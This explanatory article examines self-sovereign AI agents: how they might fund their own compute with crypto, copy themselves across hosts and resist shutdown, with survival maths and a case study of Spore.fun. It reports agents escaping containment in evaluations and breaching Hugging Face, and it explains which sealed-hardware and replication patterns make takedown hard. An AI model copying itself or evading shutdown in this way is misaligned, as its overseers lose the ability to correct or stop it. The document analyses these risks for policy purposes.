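# Self-sovereign AI agents and the prospect of lawless cybercrime online

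## What a self-sovereign agent is

A self-sovereign agent is an AI system that earns its own money, pays for its own computing and keeps running without a human operator. According to *Sovereign Agents* (Hu and Rong, 2026), people who build on blockchains use the phrase for software that holds its own digital keys and buys its own computing power. During 2026, computer scientists and policy analysts began treating the idea as a problem for law and security.

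Suppose an agent of this kind runs an invoice fraud. The money goes into an account that only the agent can open, and the agent uses some of it to rent the servers it runs on. Whoever launched the agent has died, lost interest, or stayed anonymous. Investigators may reconstruct the whole crime and still have nobody to arrest, and shutting down one server does not help much if copies of the agent are running on others.

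Nobody has yet documented a complete self-sovereign agent. Qu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) acknowledge this in *Self-Sovereign Agent* and attribute it mainly to economics, since running costs may still exceed what an agent can earn. They nevertheless call such agents "a near-term possibility". The policy writer Dean Ball calls their arrival inevitable in Hyperdimensional's *on the loose*. How soon they seem likely to arrive depends partly on how they are defined, and the definitions differ more than their shared vocabulary suggests.

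### The basic terms

An AI agent is an AI model joined to software that lets it act. Homeland Security Newswire's *Organizations Need to Prove That Their AI Agents Can Shut Down* calls this software a "harness", which connects the model to files, accounts and tools and so determines what the agent can do. With it, a model that could otherwise only answer questions can search maintenance records, prepare an order and change a setting, one step after another. An agent's operator is the person or organisation that runs it, pays for it and can switch it off. Writers on law and economics often say "principal" instead, meaning the party an agent acts for.

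The model itself is a vast collection of numbers called weights. Anyone with a copy of the weights and suitable hardware can run it. Some developers keep their weights private and sell access to the model, while others release "open-weight" models that anyone can download. Running a model, known as inference, takes compute, meaning processors and time on them, which most users rent. Ball points out that this makes large language models unusual, since an extra copy of an ordinary program costs almost nothing to run. Somebody has to pay for the hardware and electricity that each extra copy of a leading model needs, so an agent with no operator needs an income.

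The agent also needs somewhere to keep its money, and banks want to know who their customers are. A crypto wallet avoids this problem because anyone with its secret key can spend the digital money it holds, without a bank or proof of identity. *Giving AI Agents Access to Cryptocurrency*, a 2025 position paper, traces new kinds of harm to this arrangement and lists anonymity and autonomy among the things an agent gains from it.

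This independence is limited because, although nobody can disable the agent's wallet, a company may be able to freeze much of the money in it. The payment systems now emerging for agents run overwhelmingly on stablecoins, tokens whose value follows the dollar. The companies behind the two largest, Circle and Tether, can freeze tokens and do so when sanctions authorities ask. Allen, Anchuri and colleagues (2026) make this point in *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto*, a survey for the Initiative for CryptoCurrencies and Contracts (IC3), a group of university and industry researchers.

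### Four properties and four levels

The fullest definition comes from Qu and colleagues, who work at the National University of Singapore and the University of California, Berkeley. For Qu and colleagues, a self-sovereign agent is a persistent AI system that sustains its own operation by acquiring and allocating resources, and that plans, decides and acts through digital interfaces without ongoing human participation. It has four properties:

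- *Operational independence*: the agent uses tools, runs programs and deals with online services while no human oversees it in real time.
- *Resource autonomy*: it obtains and spends enough money, compute or paid services to keep going without a fixed human sponsor.
- *Persistence*: it can move, copy or restart itself on other machines, which makes it hard for any one party to shut it down alone.
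- *Adaptive capability*: it changes its behaviour, strategies or tools when conditions change.

The four properties do not include freedom to choose goals. Qu and colleagues deliberately consider only agents that pursue an objective written by a developer, such as long-term survival or steady revenue, and that change only their methods. A program with the fixed instruction to make money could therefore qualify. Ball, summarising the same properties, sets a more demanding standard by describing operational independence as the ability to decide what the agent wants to do. Consciousness plays no part in either account. Ball argues that any capable agent with a distant objective has reason to guard its money, credentials and copies, because losing them would frustrate the objective.

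Qu and colleagues arrange the properties into four levels, and the ways to stop an agent change from one level to the next.

At level 1 the agent is an advanced tool. It can browse the web, run code and carry out tasks with many steps, but a human sponsor supplies the accounts, the compute and the means of payment. The sponsor can stop it by ending the process or revoking its credentials.

An agent reaches level 2 when it controls its own funds and its expected income at least covers its running costs. Some of the services it needs are already on sale. *Afterlife Delegation Protocol* (2026) notes that an agent can buy inference on open-weight models with cryptocurrency and without opening an account. But a level 2 agent still runs as a single copy, on a particular host or on an account tied to somebody's identity. If the host shuts that copy down, the agent stops, however much money it has.

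A level 3 agent can rent a new server, transfer its keys, policies and memory there, and resume work without human help. It can therefore survive the loss of any single machine and continue as a lineage of copies. Hosts and authorities can still end the lineage if they remove copies faster than new ones appear. They can also end it by cutting off its income. A lineage that cannot change its methods loses its income once a platform changes its rules or a line of work stops paying.

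An agent's keys, policies and memory do not include the model's weights. An agent that buys inference from the company that owns the model could run on fifty servers and still stop working when that company closes its account. Ball's version of the persistence property is stricter, because it has the agent move the weights, and the code that runs them, between providers. This suggests the agent would need an open-weight model or a stolen one.

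Level 4 adds reliable self-modification. The agent proposes changes to its own tools and code, tests them, adopts them and reverses those that fail, so that it can find new income when its existing sources stop paying. Qu and colleagues call the result "launch-and-detach", meaning that the agent keeps running regardless of what its developer wants, and no single company or authority directs it. Stopping it requires several parties to act together. Courts might freeze or seize its funds, cloud companies might watch for unusual patterns of automated server rental, and platforms might demand proof that a customer is human. Qu and colleagues expect controls like these to reduce the number of such agents without eliminating them.

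An agent need not reach the levels in order. One that copied itself onto stolen computing power would have persistence before it had any income. Qu and colleagues do not think that anyone has built an agent at the highest level. They regard long tasks as the main technical obstacle, because small early errors accumulate over many steps, and they consider it an open problem for an agent to modify itself without breaking something else.

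### What other definitions make essential

Hu and Rong instead ask who can decisively intervene when a system has to stop. They use "sovereignty" narrowly, to mean that in practice no one can unilaterally override a system's continued existence. On this view, an agent's sovereignty comes from the infrastructure it runs on, not from the AI itself. Hu and Rong therefore separate sovereignty from autonomy. An agent on an ordinary cloud service may act for weeks without instructions and still have no sovereignty, because the cloud company can switch it off. A crude program that follows rigid rules may have a great deal of sovereignty if no single party can shut it down.

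Apart from the blockchain, two technologies matter most to Hu and Rong's argument: the trusted execution environment and the decentralised compute network. A trusted execution environment is a sealed part of a processor whose contents even the machine's owner cannot read or alter. An agent that stores its keys there hides them from everyone, including the person who launched it. In a decentralised compute network, thousands of independent owners rent out hardware under rules that software enforces, so no single owner can remove an agent from the network. Hu and Rong call the resistance of such layers to interference "infrastructural hardness", and they treat it as a matter of degree.

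Hu and Rong's examples vary in how self-sovereign they are. Spore.fun, a project launched in 2024, hosts agents that keep their keys in sealed hardware on a decentralised network, issue their own digital tokens to raise money and can create further agents. According to Hu and Rong, even the original developers cannot terminate them. Truth Terminal, a chatbot by the researcher Andy Ayrey, asked for and received $50,000 in Bitcoin from the investor Marc Andreessen. It may have controlled its money, but it reached the public through an account that X could have suspended at any time.

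The word "unilaterally" matters because people acting together can sometimes stop what nobody can stop alone. In 2016 the Ethereum community stopped The DAO, a contract that had gone wrong, but this required a contested change to the entire network (Hu and Fangting, 2026, *Agent Inheritance Protocol*). So "cannot be stopped" often means that stopping it takes collective action, which is slow and expensive. That is a serious problem for a police force with a warrant.

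In the IC3 survey, Allen and colleagues coin the term "unstoppable autonomous agents" for autonomous agents that nobody can shut down. Their definition treats wallets, social-media accounts and other tools as optional, whereas money is central for Qu and colleagues. They are also more sceptical about how much has been achieved. They report that models could already make working copies of themselves on the same machine but could not yet fully replicate onto outside infrastructure, where identity checks were a particular obstacle. Coin Insider's *IC3 Says Crypto Cannot Solve AI Trust Alone* reports a related caution from the same researchers, that giving an agent a wallet does not by itself make it independent.

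In November 2026 the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, published Ben Hayum's report *Sovereign Agents*, which instead distinguishes agents by their purpose. It opens with disclosures from that summer. According to CNAS's *Reports* page, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta each said publicly that agents had escaped containment during cybersecurity evaluations. Hayum classes those agents, which broke out while working on a task, as "persistent agents". His "sovereign agents" would seek their own survival indefinitely, obtaining compute, copying themselves across networks and resisting shutdown.

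Hayum describes three ways an agent could come to seek survival, according to the Serbian newspaper Novosti's article *Najveći rizik AI su agenti koji teže sopstvenom opstanku bez nadzora*. Someone may give it survival as a goal. Someone may give it a task that is impossible or too long to finish. Or the agent may conclude that continuing to exist is the best way to carry out whatever task it has. Only the first requires someone to want the agent to seek survival. Hayum's example is Conway, a platform launched in February 2026 whose makers claimed to have built an AI that could fund, copy and improve itself without human help. He thinks agents' abilities were limited at the time but have advanced considerably since.

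Qu and colleagues use "persistence" to mean the ability to survive a shutdown by moving elsewhere, which is close to what Hayum's *sovereign* agents have and his *persistent* ones lack. The definitions also differ in substance. Hayum distinguishes agents by what they are trying to do, which outsiders may find hard to establish, while the other definitions depend on what would happen if someone tried to stop the agent. A translation-selling agent that runs on a decentralised network and has no drive to survive could be just as hard to switch off as one that aims to survive indefinitely.

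### Rogue and self-sovereign

A rogue agent acts against its operator's wishes or against the law. Ball insists that this is separate from self-sovereignty, and the incident that prompted his essay shows why. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing got out onto the internet and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, without any human's knowledge or approval. The agents were clearly rogue, but their weights never left OpenAI's own computers, and they did not try to copy themselves or find other compute. Hyperdimensional observes that someone could have physically cut the power to the machines as a last resort.

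Most agents are neither rogue nor self-sovereign. The maintenance agent that prepares an order for its employer, using the employer's account, is typical.

A self-sovereign agent could operate within the law, taking freelance work to pay its hosting bills and harming nobody. Ball expects some self-sovereign agents to contribute usefully to society. The closest real example is Spore.fun, whose agents support themselves by issuing tokens, although Hu and Fangting note that observers recorded them opportunistically exploiting the mechanics of the platforms they used. The agents also depend on tokens as their only source of income, which is one reason Qu and colleagues do not count them as fully self-sovereign.

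The clearest example of an agent that is both self-sovereign and rogue is still fictional. Qu and colleagues cite *Daemon*, a 2006 novel by Daniel Suarez in which a distributed computer program keeps running after its creator dies and recruits people to murder two programmers who had worked on its launch.

Once the operator has gone, the agent has no operator's wishes to defy, so the only remaining test of whether it is "rogue" is whether it breaks the law. At present, an operator who notices an agent misbehaving can correct it long before a court hears of it, and more easily than a court could. A self-sovereign agent has no operator to do this.

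### Release, escape and abandonment

Someone could release such an agent on purpose. Ball reports meeting people, some of them well funded, who told him they intend to release swarms of self-sovereign agents, either as a kind of performance art or because they believe computation can never be unsafe. This is one writer's account of unnamed people, and it doesn't show that they are able to do it.

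Qu and colleagues add a more ordinary motive, profit. An agent that does not depend on any one platform is less exposed to suspended accounts and changed rules, so its developer may earn more by giving up some control. They sketch three ways of handling the money. If all the copies share a wallet with the developer, the developer can collect the earnings and restrain the copies by withdrawing funds. If each copy has its own wallet, the developer has no income from the copies and no control over them. In an intermediate arrangement, each copy keeps what it needs and passes part of its surplus to the developer, as a sort of tax. Qu and colleagues expect the arrangements that pay the developer to appear first. If they are right, many early agents will have no operator who can switch them off, but they will have a beneficiary and a payment trail that leads to one.

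They also foresee people releasing agents purely as experiments, with builders who are hard to identify, and compare such releases to the beginnings of Bitcoin, the World Wide Web and the GNU free-software project. Only Bitcoin fits the point about identity, because the people who started the other two were publicly known.

The route to self-sovereignty that has drawn the most attention since the summer is escape from a developer. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that AI companies can no longer guarantee that their agents will stay inside test environments, and researchers who examined the Hugging Face attack doubt that better security controls alone will prevent a repeat. To become self-sovereign, an escaped agent would also have to copy itself to outside machines and keep them running. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) uses the term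 "rogue replication" for cases where one or a few agents copy themselves, secure compute and evade shutdown, creating a population that outlives the task and runs without anyone's authorisation. The organisation that deployed the original may believe that it has retired every copy. Outsiders could still attribute the copies' actions to that organisation, because an escaped agent, unlike one released anonymously, has an identifiable developer.

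An agent can end up without an owner even if nobody planned it and no security failed. Hu and Fangting describe an owner who deploys an agent to trade or sell analysis, lets it pay its own bills and collects the surplus. If the owner dies or loses the keys, or is an online collective whose members gradually leave, the agent keeps running. Hu and Fangting call such an agent "feralized", by analogy with domestic animals that establish themselves in the wild. They expect its behaviour to drift, because nobody corrects it any more and the market still rewards whatever brings in money. They distinguish this merely ownerless agent from a fully self-sovereign one, which would act as its own principal, hold property and name its own heirs.

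Hu and Fangting's paper is speculative design, built around a fictional technical standard dated 2035, and it does not count how many agents have lost their owners. The mechanism is simple, but it requires an agent that already pays its own way, because an agent at level 1 stops soon after its sponsor stops paying. On a blockchain, an agent whose wallet runs out of money freezes, then restarts when anyone adds funds, perhaps decades later. The ledger also does not record when an owner abandons an agent, and Hu and Fangting note that a wallet whose owner has died looks exactly like one whose owner is asleep.

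## How an agent could earn enough to pay for its own computing

An agent with no operator lasts only as long as its money does. Qu and colleagues express this as a break-even condition, which an agent has to meet before it can do without a sponsor:

E[R] ≥ C(inference) + C(tools) + C(cloud) + C(transactions) + C(retries)

R is the agent's total revenue over a chosen period, such as a day or a week, and E[R] is the revenue it can expect on average. The costs on the right cover the same period:

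- *Inference* is the cost of running the model.
- *Tools* covers the outside services that the agent pays for, including calls to other companies' models.
- *Cloud* is the rent for servers and storage.
- *Transactions* means the fees for moving cryptocurrency.
- *Retries* covers the model calls and service charges that the agent wastes on failed attempts.

The condition only has to hold on average, so an agent can meet it and still run out of money in a bad month. Qu and colleagues therefore expect the agent to keep a reserve.

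### A worked example

Qu and colleagues quote two figures that allow a rough comparison of an agent's income with its computing costs. In 2025 a LinkedIn user named Benavides reported that an AI agent had published more than 2,000 blog posts and earned about $200 within a week. MiniMax, a Chinese AI company, reports that its M2.5 model costs about $1 an hour to run under certain configurations. Running the model for all 168 hours of a week would therefore cost about $168, leaving about $32 to cover tools, servers, fees, failures and bans.

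The $32 is calculated from figures for two different systems, so no single agent made it. Benavides's agent may have used a more expensive model or run for only a few hours a day, and a model that costs $1 an hour might have earned less.

The margin is also thin, and would disappear if revenue fell by 16% or the running cost rose from $1 to $1.19 an hour. Retries that added a fifth to the inference bill would cost $33.60 and turn the profit into a loss. If a platform banned the agent for one week and the agent kept running, it would need more than five normal weeks to recover the $168 it spent. Halving the running cost to 50 cents an hour would raise the surplus from $32 to $116, and an agent that shut down whenever it had no work would pay for far fewer than 168 hours.

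By November 2026 the price of inference depended heavily on the model. Developers usually charge by the token, a fragment of a word that the model reads or writes. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026), Fable 5.2 costs $8 per million tokens read and $40 per million written. Meta charges $0.10 per million tokens read for Muse Ember, a model for repetitive agent tasks, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model*. That is one-eightieth of Fable 5.2's price for reading. An agent that wrote 25,000 tokens an hour with Fable 5.2 would spend $1 an hour on writing alone.

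An hourly cost can mislead, though, because a stronger model may finish valuable work sooner. Kryukov and Petrov (2026) report tests of AI models on programming tasks in Ruby on Rails, a toolkit for building websites. In September 2026, Claude Fable 5.1 succeeded in 58 of 63 attempts for $75, or $1.29 per success. Its predecessor, Fable 5, succeeded in 57 for $146, about twice as much per success. The median attempt with Fable 5.1 took 5.4 minutes, so a model working nonstop at this rate would cost very roughly $13 an hour. An agent could easily cover that by selling fixes at $20 each, but not by selling blog posts at ten cents each.

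The $200 is harder to update, since it is one person's account of one week. Demand for paid writing has since fallen. Huxiu's *扒了自由职业平台的数据，我发现普通人赚外快越来越难了* (2026) cites an analysis by the data company Vollna of more than 2.2 million projects posted in 2025 on Upwork, a freelance marketplace. It found that postings for writing had dropped by 32%. A blog earns money differently, so this doesn't give a new weekly figure, but it suggests that $200 is more likely a high estimate than a low one.

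### What agents can earn from freelance work

Freelance projects pay far more than ten cents each, and the client can refuse the result. The best evidence on whether agents could do them comes from a test introduced in *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025). The Center for AI Safety, a research organisation, developed the test with the data company Scale AI.

Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)* measures how often AI agents can complete freelance projects to a professional standard. Researchers gathered 550 projects from 358 verified freelancers on Upwork and kept 240 of them. Each project includes the client's brief, the input files, the professional's finished work, and a record of the time and cost. An agent gets the brief and files and must produce the finished work, such as an animated advertisement, a floor plan or a 3D model of a ring. Three human evaluators then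 decide by majority whether a reasonable client would accept the result as at least equal to the professional's. The share of projects that pass is the "automation rate". The median project took a human 11.5 hours and cost $200, but a minority of large projects raise the average price to $632.60.

When the index appeared in October 2025, the best agent, Manus, passed only 2.5% of the projects. Evaluators judged 45.6% of the failures to be poor-quality work, some of it "child-like", and 35.7% to be incomplete. By mid-2026 Claude Fable 5 had the best score, 15.8%, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. In November Fable 5.2 reached 41.3%, about twice the scores of Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra. Hinchcliffe (2026) calculates in *The Looming Labor Cliff* that the top score had doubled roughly every three months. That pace cannot last much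 longer, since one more doubling would take the score above 80%.

An agent can pass a project and still lose money on it. The evaluators originally allowed each agent to spend up to $30 on a project. At a 2.5% pass rate and the average price of $632.60, an agent could expect to earn about $16 per attempt. The Center for AI Safety raised the limit to $150 for Fable 5 because the model costs more per token. At its 15.8% pass rate, the expected income was about $100 per attempt. At 41.3% it would be about $261, which is more than the $150 limit. Actual costs were probably below the limits, because the Center set them so that not too many attempts would reach them.

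On these figures, the best agents may have become profitable at this kind of work during 2026, but the result depends on the large projects. An agent that took only projects priced near the median of $200 would expect to earn $83 per attempt at the latest pass rate. It would make money if each attempt cost $50 and lose money if each cost $150. The calculation also assumes that agents pass expensive projects as often as cheap ones. The Center's finding that success rates did not fall as projects took humans longer gives this assumption some support.

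The index excludes projects that need direct contact with a client, but a self-sovereign agent would have to find clients, outbid other freelancers and answer questions. Even at the latest score, clients would reject nearly six in ten of its projects, and a freelancer with that record would soon struggle to get hired.

An agent could improve its record by submitting only its good work, but agents are poor judges of what is good. The Center for AI Safety built an automated judge, calibrated it on earlier models, and then tried it on two newer ones. It accepted 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, while human evaluators accepted 6.25%. In one project, GPT-5.5 had made a crude, misshapen 3D model of a bathroom and used an image generator to fake a picture of it. The Center got better results by having a separate critic agent review each piece of work before submission, but every round of review adds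 to the inference bill.

Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, make a broader objection. For the research group Epoch AI, they reviewed the Remote Labor Index and two similar tests, and they expect progress on such tests to go along with real usefulness. But the tasks are well defined and largely self-contained, so a high score would not show that AI can do a whole job. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reports that Epoch AI later tried six models, including those two, on work from its own office, and none met the standard it sets for employees. An agent can still earn money without meeting that standard, provided that somebody else has already divided the work into clear projects.

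### Tests that measure profit

Qu and colleagues wrote in April 2026 that no comprehensive benchmark measured revenue and operating costs together. The Remote Labor Index comes close. One of its measures, "dollars earned", adds up the original price of every project that an agent passes, but it does not subtract what the agent spent. Another, "cost savings", compares the agent's cost with the human's and counts a failed project as a saving of zero. That makes sense for a client who can go back to a human, but an agent that pays its own bills would lose the money it spent on the failed project.

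Vending-Bench tests commercial judgement more directly by having a model run a simulated vending-machine business. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 reports that Fable 5 did best at the "high" effort setting, not the maximum, so paying for more thinking beyond that level did not improve the result. The customers are simulated, though, and a good score does not establish that real people would buy from the agent or that its income would cover the cost of its inference.

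### Agents that have tried

Truth Terminal, Andy Ayrey's chatbot, is the best-known agent to have acquired money of its own. Qu and colleagues cite a BBC article whose headline describes it as a crypto millionaire. Little of this money resembled wages. Marc Andreessen gave it $50,000, and most of the rest came from a memecoin, a cryptocurrency launched as a joke, which an anonymous person created in October 2024 and the bot promoted on X. Ayrey reviewed the bot's posts before they appeared, so a human took part in the promotion that made the coin valuable.

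Qu and colleagues call Truth Terminal a partial form of self-sovereign agent. It received far more money than an agent costs to run. Andreessen's gift alone would pay for almost six years of inference at $1 an hour. But a memecoin's price depends on public attention, and a chatbot can't expect to attract as much once many others have promoted memecoins.

Conway was a more deliberate attempt. *Web 4.0 and the Accountability Vacuum* (Tews and Kolpakov, 2026) describes the reasoning behind it. A chatbot needs a human to type a prompt, a coding agent needs somebody to grant it access, and a payment system requires an account. Conway's makers proposed removing these requirements so that agents could buy and sell, copy themselves and give their successors starting funds. The agents would follow unchangeable "constitutions", an idea borrowed from the written principles that Anthropic uses for its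 models.

Tews and Kolpakov ask what would enforce such a constitution once an agent can rewrite the program that runs it, and whether its copies would keep the rules. They call the approach "AI safety by assertion". Their criticism concerns control and legal responsibility, and they report no earnings for any Conway agent. The makers' claim to have built an AI that funds itself is therefore, so far, only about what the design permits. A Conway agent that ran on money from the person who launched it would still be at level 1.

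The blogging agent earned much less than Truth Terminal, but it is the better example of a business. It was paid for what it made and published, and it didn't depend on a wealthy supporter. However, one week of earnings, with no record of its costs, doesn't show that it could have supported itself.

### Paying without a bank account

Conway's plan relies on programs being able to pay one another, a problem that is mostly solved. An agent needs stablecoins in a crypto wallet and sellers who will deal with a program. The web has long reserved an error code, 402, for "payment required", and a standard called x402 uses it. The agent requests data or computing time from a server, which replies with the code and a price. The agent then signs a stablecoin payment, repeats the request and receives what it paid for, with no password or monthly invoice.

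The crypto company Coinbase presents agents paying for online services as one of the uses of x402 in its documentation (Gong, 2026, *Agent-to-Agent Finance*). Google has published another framework for payments by agents, called AP2. Qu and colleagues name OpenRouter, a service that gives access to many models, as one of the sellers of inference that accept cryptocurrency.

The fees depend partly on the type of account an agent uses. On Ethereum, a large blockchain, the simplest account needs only a private key. *Toward Web 4.0* (Xia, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that a transfer from one takes 21,000 units of "gas", the unit in which Ethereum charges for computation. Setting up a programmable account, which can apply its own rules to each payment, takes 381,489 units, about eighteen times as much. An agent that wanted only to save money would choose the account with the fewest built-in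 controls.

Earning money is harder for an agent than spending it. Gong lists the requirements for entering ordinary finance, including opening an account, passing identity and money-laundering checks, and agreeing on who is liable. In decentralised finance, where programs on a blockchain handle lending and trading, a software-controlled address can take part without meeting any of them. Gong therefore expects people to experiment with financial agents there first, but adds that easier access does not make decentralised finance safer.

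Most of the work that the Remote Labor Index measures came from verified freelancers on a marketplace that pays in ordinary money. A self-sovereign agent might be able to produce the same animation or floor plan but have no account through which to sell it. It could look for clients who pay in stablecoins, but it would have to win their trust without a legal name or an employer. Developers are working on registries where agents could build a reputation. Xia and colleagues found that only two of the thirteen Ethereum standards written specifically for AI agents had reached their final form, although people already use many standards that are still drafts.

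The law may also apply to payments that avoid the banks. Tews and Kolpakov argue that an agent that moves USDC, Circle's stablecoin, without human approval may be running a regulated money-transmission business in the United States. They say American rules on money laundering and sanctions are poorly suited to such payments because they depend on someone being able to identify the parties. It is unclear under current law who would be responsible. Companies that serve agents could protect themselves by asking for a human's identity, which an agent with no operator would not have.

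### Would competition leave any profit?

Dean Ball argues in Hyperdimensional that even an agent that gets past these obstacles and finds lawful paid work is unlikely to prosper. He thinks some self-sovereign agents will do piecework on sites such as Upwork and Amazon's Mechanical Turk, but that competition will lower the pay until it provides only "subsistence".

The argument depends on how easily agents can enter a market. If one agent makes $32 a week from a certain kind of work, anyone with access to the same model can start another. Each newcomer has a reason to charge a little less, and the price falls until revenue barely covers costs. Cheaper inference would not restore the profit for long, because competitors would get the same saving and soon pass it on to customers. A self-sovereign agent would also compete with agents that have operators, bank accounts and verified profiles, and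 an operator may be willing to run one at a loss for a while.

Evidence from freelance marketplaces partly supports Ball's argument. According to Huxiu, the number of Upwork contracts for generative AI and creative production rose by 90% year on year in the first quarter of 2026, while average income per contract fell by 13%. Ball would predict more work at lower prices. But by these figures, total income from the contracts grew by about 65%, so demand was then growing much faster than prices were falling. Lower prices also don't prove lower profits, because the cost of doing the work may have fallen further.

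Agents could also lose work to clients who use chatbots themselves. Upwork's managers said that AI had hit contracts worth $500 or less, and Huxiu attributes this to clients who now do small jobs with tools such as ChatGPT. Entry-level projects on Upwork fell by 29.3% in the first half of 2026, compared with 19.1% across the whole market. A client who can get a poster or a translation from a chatbot has no reason to hire an agent running on a similar model. The work best suited to agents may therefore disappear from the market before competition reduces its price to cost.

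OpenAI's *Work at the Frontier*, a study with Upwork published in November 2026, found that AI-related projects had larger budgets and involved more hours. This is compatible with the fall in income per contract, because the two findings cover different groups of projects, and a larger budget spread over more hours need not mean higher pay per hour. But it suggests that the better-paid work is in larger assignments, which are difficult for an agent without a human behind it. Clients ask for expert-level experience in nearly half of the AI-related computing projects on Upwork, and Huxiu reports that the people who gain most from AI are those who can take responsibility for a complicated result.

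Qu and colleagues reply to doubts about income by arguing that an agent can support itself with profit from one narrow field or from occasional bursts of work. They add that more such fields will open up as models become cheaper. The programming tests fit this description, since a model that can fix a certain type of website for $1.29 needs only a few paying customers a day.

This shows that a niche can exist, but not that an agent can keep it. Anyone with access to the same model, including the customers, can do the work at the same low cost. To keep a niche profitable, the agent needs something that keeps competitors out, such as private data, a good reputation or regular clients. Otherwise it has to keep finding new niches faster than others copy them, which would take the adaptive ability of a level 4 agent.

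The two positions are closer than they seem. An agent at subsistence covers its costs, so Ball's argument allows lawful self-sovereign agents to exist. They would lack the surplus an agent needs to pay for copies of itself on new hosts. Ball is unsure how many such agents there will be, and describes one possible future in which working alone is not very profitable and few agents do it.

An agent that only breaks even on average would also run out of money eventually, however large its reserve, because its weekly profit varies. This gives it a strong reason to look for more profitable work, and Ball expects many agents to find it in crime.

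## How an agent could keep running when others try to stop it

An agent that pays its bills can still lose its server, so a persistent agent has to keep starting copies of itself elsewhere. Qu and colleagues express the condition for its survival as a comparison of two rates:

λ(spawn) > λ(takedown)

The left side is the rate at which new, working copies come online. The right side is the rate at which others take copies down. A copy that starts but cannot cover its running costs adds to the left side only briefly. It makes sense to count bankrupt and broken copies on the right side too, since they are lost just as if a host had removed them.

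### Why a growing line can still die out

A line of copies can meet this condition and still die out, because the rates are averages and a young line has few copies to lose. Population biologists model the same problem as a birth-death process. Suppose each copy starts new copies at an average rate of λ a week and is removed at an average rate of μ a week, and what happens to one copy has no effect on the rest. Let q be the probability that a line beginning with one copy eventually dies out.

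The next thing to happen to that copy is either a removal, with probability μ/(λ + μ), or the start of a second copy, with probability λ/(λ + μ). A removal ends the line. If a second copy starts, there are two lines, and both have to die out, which has probability q². Therefore:

q = μ/(λ + μ) + [λ/(λ + μ)] × q²

This equation has two solutions, q = 1 and q = μ/λ. The correct one is μ/λ when λ is greater than μ. Otherwise it is 1, and the line is certain to die out. With n copies at the start, all n lines have to die out, so the probability of extinction when λ is greater than μ is (μ/λ)ⁿ.

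If λ = 1.1 and μ = 1, copies start 10% faster than they disappear, but a line that begins with one copy still has a 91% chance of eventually dying out, and a 77% chance of doing so within four weeks. The chance of eventually dying out falls to 39% for a line that begins with ten copies and to under 1% for one that begins with fifty. After a year, lines that began with one copy have an average size of about 180 copies, but this average is misleading because roughly 91 in every hundred have died out and the other nine have grown to about 2,000 copies each.

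Timing therefore matters a great deal in stopping such an agent. Random removals at a rate of 1 a week for each copy would probably wipe out a line that had just started, but would almost certainly fail against fifty copies. To stop those fifty, defenders would have to raise the removal rate above the spawn rate. If they doubled it to 2 a week for each copy, extinction would be certain, and the line would shrink to an average of less than one copy in about four and a half weeks.

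The formula also assumes that removals are unrelated, but real ones often would not be. Suppose forty of the fifty copies run on one cloud company's servers and the company closes the account behind them. The line drops to ten copies, and its chance of dying out rises from under 1% to 39%. A shared signature, such as the same unusual software or payments from the same wallet, could similarly let defenders find many copies at once. Police have exploited shared weaknesses of this kind against botnets, which are networks of hijacked computers.

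If an event that removed every copy had a 2% chance of happening each week, an agent would have at most a 35% chance of lasting a year, however many copies it had. It would be certain to die out eventually. What the copies have in common matters as much as how many there are, because fifty copies that depend on one supplier may be little safer than one.

The rates at which an agent copies itself and people remove the copies would not stay constant. Each new copy needs money, and if the copies became numerous enough to cause trouble, people would put more effort into removing them.

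### Sealed hardware and the people who can still intervene

The copies' most obvious shared weakness is the person who launched them, because that person would normally hold the passwords. Sealing the agent's keys in a trusted execution environment, a protected area of the processor, can remove this weakness. The processor can also produce a signed statement, called an attestation, that shows outsiders exactly which program is running. Customers can then trust the program without trusting the machine's owner.

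Without the agent's keys, the deployer cannot spend its money, sign instructions in its name or read its memory. If the program also has no stop command for the deployer and runs on strangers' hardware, the deployer may have no more control over it than anyone else.

Hu and Rong argue that responsibility spreads across six layers of infrastructure: cables and data centres, internet protocols, the blockchain, the marketplace for rented hardware, the sealed processor and the agent itself. Whoever runs one layer has a reasonable excuse for what happens in the layers above. A cable company does not inspect the traffic it carries, and a person who rents out a sealed processor cannot see what it is computing. Nobody can fine or imprison the agent at the top. Hu and Rong compare this to what the political theorist Dennis Thompson called the "problem of many hands", in which many people contribute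 to an outcome and none seems fully responsible for it.

A host that cannot see inside a sealed program can still stop it. Sealing protects the program's secrets and prevents tampering, but the host can switch off the machine, which ends that copy. Hu and Rong say that hosts cannot comply with orders that depend on the content of a computation. A host could still comply with an order to turn off a particular machine, if investigators could work out which one.

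Hardware makers and model suppliers have less direct but broader power. According to Hu and Rong, the maker of a sealed processor cannot access it remotely. But outsiders trust the attestation because the maker vouches for the chip, so if the maker withdrew its certificate, services that rely on the attestation would have reason to refuse the agent. This could affect every agent on that type of chip, along with many lawful customers. A company that supplies an agent's model can close the agent's account, and if all the copies use the same account or model, they may all stop at once.

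### What happened at Spore.fun

Spore.fun put several of these ideas into practice outside a laboratory. *Spore in the Wild* (Hu and Rong, 2025) reports a four-month study of it, based on 17,214 posts by the original agent, blockchain transactions and two rounds of interviews with core developers.

Marvin Tong and colleagues at Phala Network, which rents out sealed processors, launched the project on 25 December 2024. Each agent issued a memecoin and used the proceeds to pay for its computing. If the total value of its tokens reached $500,000, it could reproduce. The program then created a child with its own wallet, its own token and slightly altered settings, such as how often it posted on X. An agent that missed the target within a set period, for example 14 days, was supposed to shut itself down.

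The original agent had two children, called Adam and Eve, and the next three generations contained six agents, four and one. Adam and Eve averaged three children each, but the average fell to two-thirds in the next generation and a quarter in the one after that, so the line met the replication condition only at first. By May 2025 only the original was still running, with about $114,000 in its wallet.

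Speculators rushed to buy the first child agents' tokens, but other traders and bots, known as snipers, watched the wallets that paid for new launches and bought up each new token the moment it appeared. This left little for ordinary buyers and deprived the new agents of funds, without police or cloud companies having to intervene. The wider memecoin market also cooled, and all the agents were exposed to the slump because they all depended on memecoins for money. The simple formula leaves out this kind of shared risk.

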